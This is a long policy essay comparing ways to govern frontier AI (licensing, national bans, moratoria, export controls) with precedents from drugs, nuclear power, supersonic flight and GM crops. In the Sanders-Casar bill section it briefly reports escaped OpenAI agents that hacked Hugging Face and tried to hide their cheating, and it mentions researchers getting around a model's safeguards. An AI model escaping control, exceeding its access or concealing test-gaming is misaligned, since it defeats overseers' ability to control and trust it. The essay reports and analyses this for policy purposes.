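1. The developer reports how much compute it plans to use. Above 10²⁶ operations, it needs a licence. Officials could also call in a slightly smaller model, or one with an unusual design.
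2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects and its protection against theft.
3. During training, the agency lists the requirements that the finished model must meet, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
4. The developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency sets the conditions for releasing it.
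5. After release, the developer keeps watching for problems, and the agency can order a recall.

A government usually has to show that a product is dangerous before it can stop its sale. Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the applicant, who has to show that the product is safe. If the evidence is unclear, the product stays off the market.

Evidence about whether an AI model is safe is usually unclear. Engineers know how much load a wing must bear and how to test it, but they have no agreed list of what a safe model must and must not do. *Certified Safe* says that writing this list and designing reliable experiments for each item are among the main obstacles to its own plan. The standard of proof therefore matters as much as who has to meet it. A licence would block almost no releases if developers only had to show that they had run some tests, but it would amount to a ban if they had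 to show that no user could ever get around a model's safeguards, since developers don't think anyone can currently achieve that.

The legislature also has to decide how long officials may take and what happens if they miss the deadline. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling 60 days after it applied unless officials objected. Since 1962 it has had to wait for a decision. *Certified Safe* puts the official review at 6 to 10 months, whereas the clinical trials that produce the evidence take years.

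Withdrawing approval is easy for some AI models and impossible for others. When a panel blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded planes of that type until inspectors had checked them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly switch it off within hours. Once the company has published the weights, it can't recall them, so a licensing agency can only stop the model before release.

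### Permission to train and permission to release

A regulator can control the training run, the release or both. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests introducing requirements for training runs in stages. Developers would first have to notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval, which is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. There would be a separate "release gate" after training.

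Controlling only a model's release does not address two earlier risks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that developers use new models internally and test them on outside workers well before launch.

The two kinds of permission also slow development by different amounts. Suppose a developer takes nine months to produce each new model and officials take three months to review it. If no licence is required, the developer produces four models in three years. If it needs permission only to release, it still produces four, because it can train the next model during the review, but each reaches the public three months late. If it needs permission to train, each model takes twelve months and it produces three. The developer could avoid some of this delay by applying while the previous model is still in training. A release licence can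 still slow training indirectly, because a model awaiting approval brings in no money for the next training run.

The drawback of a training licence is that officials have to decide before there is a model to test. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Before training, an agency can inspect the security plan and the proposed tests, but it has to guess how dangerous the model will be.

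### The American system of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on advanced AI. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", the first outside customers, who may get it well before the public does. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

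The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal site, argues that the president could not have created one anyway without a new law or an existing power, and the order cited no such power.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two versions of the same model, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners working on cyberdefence. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

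Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models, including a rival's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

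The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day after 19 days offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and to work with officials on releasing future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

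OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared the broad release around 8 July.

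Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues that all this amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, he accepts that no single step created the system. But he says officials now set the standards, influence who gets a model early, and decide when the public can have it. OpenAI's cooperation was nominally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that nobody outside the process knows which models the framework covers or whether a developer may also share them with foreign governments. Officials had finished the framework by the start of August. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information,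 reports that in early November they declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement to settle a records lawsuit.

A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, as reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two weeks earlier, in a post that GovConWire quoted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

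Conner's description seems mostly right. A developer can still release a model without asking, so this is not an ordinary licence, but a developer that does so now risks losing the product days later. The system also lacks what makes licensing tolerable for companies, such as a published standard and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in a statute.

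The legal basis is also weak. The June letter required a licence only for exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has exported the model to that person. The company Legion Legaltech sued over this on 23 June. If the courts agreed with the company, the administration would lose its main threat, at least until it found another.

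The system has so far done little to restrain development. It took Fable away from users for 19 days and delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by about 12. Neither measure stopped anyone from training a model, and Anthropic launched another one, Sonnet 5, as the controls ended. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Delays of two or three weeks are probably too short to do either, but fear of longer ones could affect what companies choose to build.

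### Registration in China and duties in the European Union

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' capacity to control AI, groups approval, licensing and filing requirements under one criterion. These requirements slow developers by different amounts, as the Chinese and European rules show.

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion. This is formally a registration requirement, but for public chatbots it works much like a licence, because officials test the model themselves and the company waits for them to accept the filing. The tests largely cover political and other forbidden content. Official standards have required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions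 it should refuse.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, so the process doesn't keep many companies out. It also doesn't restrict development, since a company can train a model, use it internally or offer it only abroad without registering it.

The European Union's AI Act has no approval stage for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, but does not have to wait for an answer before releasing it. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,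 whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to justify the order.

| | Before release | How officials can stop a model | Permission to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary access for testing | Export control order, on doubtful legal grounds | Not needed |
| China | Assessment and filing for many public services | Refuse the filing | Not needed |
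| European Union | Tests, risk reduction and notice to the Commission | Order the company to withdraw it | Not needed |

### Medicines and proof that they work

American drug licensing grew out of two disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine only for flavour, appearance and smell, and it killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a new drug worked.

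The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the new law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the market to predict how many they would have introduced under the old law. The prediction stayed close to the earlier level, so he blamed the whole fall on the new law. He also found few signs that it had kept useless drugs off the market. Overall, he judged that it hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have.

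His estimate is probably too high. Introductions of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, before Congress acted, and they also fell in countries that had not copied the American law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold without the new rules, the rules account for a further halving, which is still a very large effect. The comparison may even understate the effect of regulation, because Britain had introduced a milder safety review of its own.

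Peltzman also counted every new drug equally. FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had held roughly steady, and that most of the missing ones were close copies of existing medicines.

The main evidence that requiring proof of effectiveness helped patients comes from drugs already on sale. The 1962 law also applied to medicines the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938, so expert panels reviewed them. By 1984 the agency had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 (about 30%) not effective. This is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that useless drugs were rare. Patients had paid for these products and in some cases had taken them instead of something that worked. Required trials also give doctors evidence about which treatments to use, and many companies would not have paid to produce that evidence otherwise.

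Strict licensing does not have to be slow. In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to decide on a drug, partly because it had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies a fee and hire more, and the typical review soon took about a year. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000 through drugs that later proved unsafe. The FDA had not lowered its standard of proof, so much of the earlier delay had not made patients safer.

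Of the precedents so far, drug approval gives the best evidence that a legal restraint can hold back a whole industry for decades. Every new drug needs approval before it can be sold in the United States. Many companies launched their drugs abroad first, but they still needed approval to sell them to American patients. A licence requirement for releasing AI models would similarly bind any company that wanted American customers and had something to lose in the United States.

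A review of the same length would hurt an AI developer more than a drug company. A patent protects a drug for years after approval, which gives the company time to earn back the cost of its trials. Competitors may surpass a frontier model within months, so a model that spent a year in review could be obsolete before release.

### Nuclear power and rules that changed during construction

For most of the history of American nuclear power, a utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another, years later, to run it. Between the two, the utility spent most of the money for the reactor and earned nothing from it.

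Several things lengthened this wait in the 1970s. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was neglecting a new environmental law and had to weigh for itself the environmental harm of every plant, even if nobody objected. The commission largely stopped issuing licences for about a year and a half while it rewrote its procedures.

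Safety rules also changed while plants were being built. A worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in 1979. Both accidents led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, to demand changes to reactors, including those still under construction. Engineers had to redraw plans, and crews tore out installed cables and pipes. Construction times rose from around six years to more than ten.

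Delay was expensive because utilities were borrowing the money. At 10% interest, a dollar spent at the start of a project costs $1.77 by the end if the project takes six years, and $3.14 if it takes twelve.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how two separate permissions can conflict. Its owner at first expected to spend about $75 million but spent close to $6 billion. By the time the plant was finished, the NRC required an emergency plan for the surrounding area, and the local county refused to take part because it thought evacuation was impossible. The plant closed in 1989 without ever selling power commercially. An AI developer that needed permission to release a model, but not to train it, would run a similar risk because it would have paid for the training before learning whether it could release the model.

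*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) provides some evidence on how much of the increase in cost came from regulation. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Among US plants finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs nearly tripled between those begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, so the accident can't explain the early increase. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea.

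All seven countries required reactors to have a licence, so licensing does not by itself make reactors steadily more expensive. But South Korea had a single state utility that kept ordering similar designs, while dozens of American utilities ordered plants that each differed a little. The comparison can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of how each country ran its licensing. It also leaves out interest, which is much of the cost of delay.

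*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had estimated.

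These findings make it hard to blame regulation for most of the problem, though it may still explain some of it, because rule changes also create work for engineers and supervisors. Much slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis and rising interest rates also led utilities to cancel more than 100 reactors, along with many coal plants.

Recent reforms support the same reading. Since 1989 utilities have been able to apply for a single licence to build and run a reactor. The first two reactors finished under this system, at Vogtle in Georgia, got their licences in 2012. They still opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, mostly because of incomplete designs and trouble with contractors.

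In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut some licensing fees and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that efficiency counted as well as safety. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming that December, about nine months ahead of schedule. Faster licensing removes one obstacle, but it will take years to learn whether companies can build the reactors cheaply.

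### Capture, delay and expertise

A common objection to licensing is that it protects large companies from small ones. If an application costs $10 million to prepare, a developer with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up with $20 million may give up. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing before the Senate in 2023, some critics suspected that he wanted to shut out competitors. In 2026 the White House showed its secret AI review framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework to be published.

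A high threshold exempts small developers, which answers part of this objection. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Neither measure helps the company that the leaders would most like to keep out, one growing fast enough to challenge them.

Capture can also mean that officials come to rely on the companies they regulate. *Certified Safe* copies the FAA's methods mainly because of the agency's safety record, yet the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes defences such as a waiting period before officials can take industry jobs, panels drawn from several interest groups, and in-house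 technical staff for the agency.

Those staff are hard to find because AI companies pay far more than governments do. Anthropic has promised to send its own specialists to work alongside government evaluators and to supply computing power for their tests. This gives officials expertise but makes them more dependent on the company, as the FAA was on Boeing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests instead that Britain keep its AI Security Institute as a separate technical body that companies are willing to work with, and have it advise an independent regulator that makes the decisions.

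The bias towards delay that Korzekwa described would affect AI licensing too. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of doing $10 billion of damage, and another month of testing would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm. If users would lose $300 million by waiting, the regulator should approve the model now. But a regulator that gives users' losses only a tenth of the weight it gives to damage would count them as $30 million and order the tests.

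The bias matters less for catastrophes. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, the extra month would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, and a sensible regulator would order the tests. This supports licensing only the few models that could plausibly do harm on that scale. There are ways to reduce the bias for other models. Deadlines, more reviewers and pressure from patients sped up the FDA. In the late 1980s people with AIDS protested outside the agency's headquarters, and it created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. People who would benefit from an unreleased AI model are less likely to know what they are missing.

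Politicians can also abuse the power to approve models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool, and prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted since 2024. Voluntary testing works while developers cooperate, but it can't stop a release by a developer that refuses. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He is more worried about abuse because the administration had already spent months fighting Anthropic over its military contract when it blocked the company's models. Without those checks, a president could block a safe model to punish its developer, or approve a dangerous one because its developer was a friend.

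## National bans and moratoria

Under a licensing system, a developer whose model fails a test can improve it and apply again. A ban has no application process, so the legislature has to decide in advance most of what a licensing agency would decide case by case. No country has yet banned the development of advanced AI, but in 2026 American legislators introduced two bills that would halt much of it, and the European Union extended its bans on particular uses of AI.

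### What a ban has to specify

A ban must specify the forbidden act, how to test for it, the penalty, any exceptions, and how the ban ends. The American ban on leaded petrol, in force since 1996, is simple on each point. Petrol sold for road vehicles may not contain more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon. An inspector can take a sample from any pump, and every competent laboratory will get the same result. Sellers who break the rule pay fines, aircraft and racing cars are exempt, and the ban lasts until Congress repeals it.

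A ban on dangerous AI is harder to write because the danger depends on what a model can do. As with a training licence, nobody can test that before the model exists, and by then someone may already have broken the ban. A model's abilities also change when users connect it to new tools, let it work for longer or train it further, so a legal model could become illegal without its developer doing anything. A developer that fears the result of a test can also test badly or skip the test.

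Legislators can avoid these problems by banning something they can measure, such as training above a set amount of compute, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. The main American bill uses both methods.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. A system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, requiring only that a system "match or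 exceed" people across a broad range of tasks.

Even the higher bar leaves open which people a model must beat and on which tasks. Suppose officials test a model on 1,000 tasks, and it beats the average adult on 700 and the best human expert on 300. It is superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second. The choice of tasks matters just as much, since a list heavy in mathematics and programming would favour the model.

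The second definition can't be tested directly and safely, because that would mean letting a model try to disempower humanity. The bill would therefore also ban systems that show warning signs, called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. These include being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and being able to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and a company's internal use would count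 as deployment.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. It quotes the sponsors' press release, which warned that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement also cited the escaped OpenAI agents, which had hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. On a plain reading, those agents showed two of the six traits in one incident.

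The objection is right about the text. The sponsors may not mind, since they want to stop work on advanced systems anyway, but the wording is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance to reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. A fairly weak model that bluffs at poker arguably deceives humans, so the ban could cover it. The sponsors could fix this by banning each trait only above a stated level, such as a measured increase in a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. Someone would then have to choose the levels and run the measurements, which is also what makes licensing difficult.

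Penalties would run to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Reason also objects that they would apply to reckless violations, where someone knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, as well as intentional ones. There is a good argument for including recklessness, because a ban on intentional violations alone would reward companies for not checking for risks. But researchers could not easily predict which risks a jury would consider serious. Many would probably stop well short of what the law prohibits, so the ban could also delay work it doesn't cover.

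### How the pause would end

The pause defines which systems it covers much more clearly than the ban does. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing system would then replace it. Developers would need a charter from the department, and they would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

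The president and the Senate would largely determine how long that takes. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but senators who objected to its powers blocked the confirmation of a director until July 2013. A similar fight over the AI department could extend a pause from months to years. But a president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules, so the condition is less secure than California's for new nuclear plants.

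The permanent ban has no condition for ending it, although a later Congress could repeal it. In October 2025 a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A legislature that adopted this condition would have to define who counts as a scientist and how many must agree.

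The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, agrees with much of the plan. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also wants a "more measured approach". The bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would not depend on them, so foreign developers could continue in the meantime.

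Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. All unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump could veto a new version, and in September he again told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligence, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

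### Casar's narrower ban

In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called it a priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

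Casar posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks. The pace was roughly double that of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

A bill on this trait alone would be easier to explain to voters, but its drafters would still have to draw a line between a programming assistant and a laboratory that runs itself. They could forbid a developer from training a new model unless a named employee had approved its design. An inspector could check company records for the approval, but the employee might approve designs that only the AI understood.

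They could instead cap how much AI speeds up research, which is closer to what Casar fears. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as before. To find AI's share of the increase, officials would have to estimate how fast the models would have improved with the same staff and chips but without AI's help. The company could dispute that estimate in every case. Either version would also require inspectors inside the company, since nobody can tell from outside who or what designed a model.

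### A national moratorium on data centres

The national pause on AI data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed avoids most of these definition problems because it uses a threshold that engineers can measure, a peak load above 20 megawatts. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March, and it went to the commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The bill differs from most local moratoria in its stated purpose. The sponsors' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) begins with warnings from AI executives about catastrophic consequences and lost jobs. Local moratoria are delaying perhaps 2% of American data centre construction, whereas a national one would apply to nearly every large AI data centre that a company wanted to start, and companies could not avoid it by moving to a neighbouring county. They could still build abroad,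 so the bill would also block exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards.

The bill's most unusual feature is that its moratorium would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Deadlock in Congress, which normally leaves AI companies free to build data centers, would instead prevent them from building, so the industry would have a strong reason to help pass a law.

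### Europe's bans on particular uses

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI but leaves the development of general-purpose models legal. Since February 2025 nobody may sell or use AI in the EU to infer the emotions of employees or pupils, for example, or to predict crimes purely from a person's profile. The Act also bans databases of face photographs scraped indiscriminately from the internet. Exceptions allow employers to use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police to use live facial recognition in public to look for a missing child. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

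A ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban in an amendment that took effect in July, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of the year. They could evidently agree on a narrow ban on a practice with obvious victims, even as they used the same amendment to postpone the Act's broader duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

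These bans have clearer tests than a ban on superintelligence, because a court can look at what an app does or what pictures it produces. But they do very little to slow AI, since the developer of an image model can add a filter and carry on training the next version. Companies outside Europe may also be hard to reach. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator used an older law to fine Clearview AI €30.5 million for scraping photographs. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

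### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people below hear as a loud bang, or sonic boom. In 1964 the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City up to eight times a day for six months to test how many booms the public would tolerate. By the end, about 27% of residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with them. The FAA proposed a ban in 1970, and from April 1973 it forbade civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over American land without special permission.

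People often blame the ban for the commercial failure of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. It did close a large market. Braniff, a Texas airline, flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980 but had to keep them just below the speed of sound, so the trip was hardly any faster than on an ordinary jet. Braniff ended the service after less than a year and a half.

Other causes were probably more important. Airlines had once reserved more than 70 Concordes. Pan Am and TWA, the most important American customers, gave up their reservations in January 1973, before the ban was final and before oil prices quadrupled. They could see the ban coming, but they were also worried about the plane's price, range and running costs. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. It was also very loud at take-off, and the authority that runs New York's Kennedy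 airport kept it out until late 1977. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the state-owned airlines of the two countries that built them.

The ban made a bad business worse, but supersonic airliners would probably have remained rare without it. Supersonic flight over the ocean stayed legal, yet no other airline bought Concorde for ocean routes. The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, fly over land, but it carried passengers for only about seven months because it was unreliable and expensive to run.

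The rule may have had a larger effect later. The FAA limited speed, which is easy to measure, although the public had complained about noise. The rule therefore treated a quiet supersonic aircraft the same as a loud one, so for decades companies had little reason to pay for quieter designs. Engineers later learned to shape an aircraft so that the boom reaches the ground as a soft thump. In January 2025, a test plane built by Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over California with no audible boom on the ground, because at that speed and height the air bent the shock wave upwards.

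In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed limit within 180 days and to adopt a final noise standard by June 2027. No company has a supersonic airliner ready for passengers yet, so it will take years to learn how much business the rule prevented.

A compute threshold has the same weakness as the Mach 1 limit, since it may stay in force after engineers have changed how much danger a given speed or amount of compute poses. The Mach 1 limit became too strict, but a compute threshold could also become too lax, as California's may when training gets more efficient.

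### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, although no law banned them. Companies needed EU approval to sell a new GM crop, and approval required the support of a large majority of national governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Public trust in food regulators was low after British officials had wrongly assured people that beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease was safe.

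The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's halt on GM crop approvals. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approvals, and that six member states had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them. By then the EU had adopted its labelling rules and had ended the halt by approving a GM maize for import in May 2004.

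GM crop cultivation hardly resumed. In 2010 the EU approved a GM potato for cultivation, but its maker, the German company BASF, withdrew it two years later. A 2015 law then let each member state ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or economic effects, without having to show that a crop was dangerous. Within months, 17 countries had opted out of cultivation on all or most of their land.

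Spain and Portugal grow nearly all of Europe's GM crops, a single type of insect-resistant maize that covered less than 50,000 hectares in 2023. That year, US farmers planted about 75 million hectares of GM crops and Brazilian farmers more than 60 million. The area planted worldwide nearly tripled during Europe's halt, from 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004.

Europeans kept using GM crops grown elsewhere. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly from the Americas and mostly GM, to feed pigs, poultry and cattle. Meat, milk and eggs from these animals need no GM label. European policy therefore moved the planting to other continents but left most of the consumption in Europe.

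The halt slowed research. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2002. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina because too few Europeans accepted the technology. Much of this research continued elsewhere, but crops designed for European farms had little chance of reaching them.

The cost to farmers is hard to estimate. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in poor countries, and the pest that Spain's GM maize resists is a minor problem in much of northern Europe, so European farmers probably lost less than those averages suggest. On safety, a 2010 European Commission review of a decade of EU-funded research found that GM plants were not inherently riskier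 than conventionally bred ones.

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules also covered gene-edited plants. Gene editing is a newer method that can make small changes to a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants whose changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Under the agreed timetable, farmers would not benefit until about 2028, a decade after the ruling.

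### Who pays for a ban

Both the supersonic ban and the European restrictions began before many people depended on the technologies. No airline was flying supersonic routes across the United States in 1973, and few European farmers had planted GM crops in 1998. Residents who disliked sonic booms knew how a repeal would harm them, while the passengers who might have enjoyed faster flights had never experienced them. Procedure also favoured keeping the restrictions, because the FAA had to write a new rule to lift the speed limit and a large majority of European governments had to back a new crop.

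Some AI bans have more of this advantage than others. A ban on future superintelligence would take nothing away from today's users, but the bill's ban on precursor traits could remove models that hundreds of millions of people and many companies already use. Those users would press Congress to repeal it. The sponsors could make the law last longer by exempting existing models, but companies would then keep the systems that the sponsors consider dangerous.

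Lawmakers face a similar choice about imports. European shoppers barely noticed the restrictions on GM crops because animal feed kept arriving from Brazil. If Congress banned only the training of advanced AI, Americans could still use foreign models over the internet. The ban might last because they would barely notice it, but it would do little to slow AI worldwide. The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban possession and deployment. That would prevent much of the use of foreign models, but Americans would feel the loss directly, and more so as those models improved.

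An AI developer could also move its research abroad, as BASF did. Its researchers could be working in London or Singapore within weeks. They would need many advanced chips there, and American companies design most of those.

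## Export controls

Export controls make it illegal to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or buyers without a licence. If a developer moves abroad, its former government can use them to try to stop anyone from selling it chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit the computing power of Chinese AI developers. Unlike a ban or a licensing law, they leave developers in the country that imposes them free to keep developing AI.

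### What makes chips controllable

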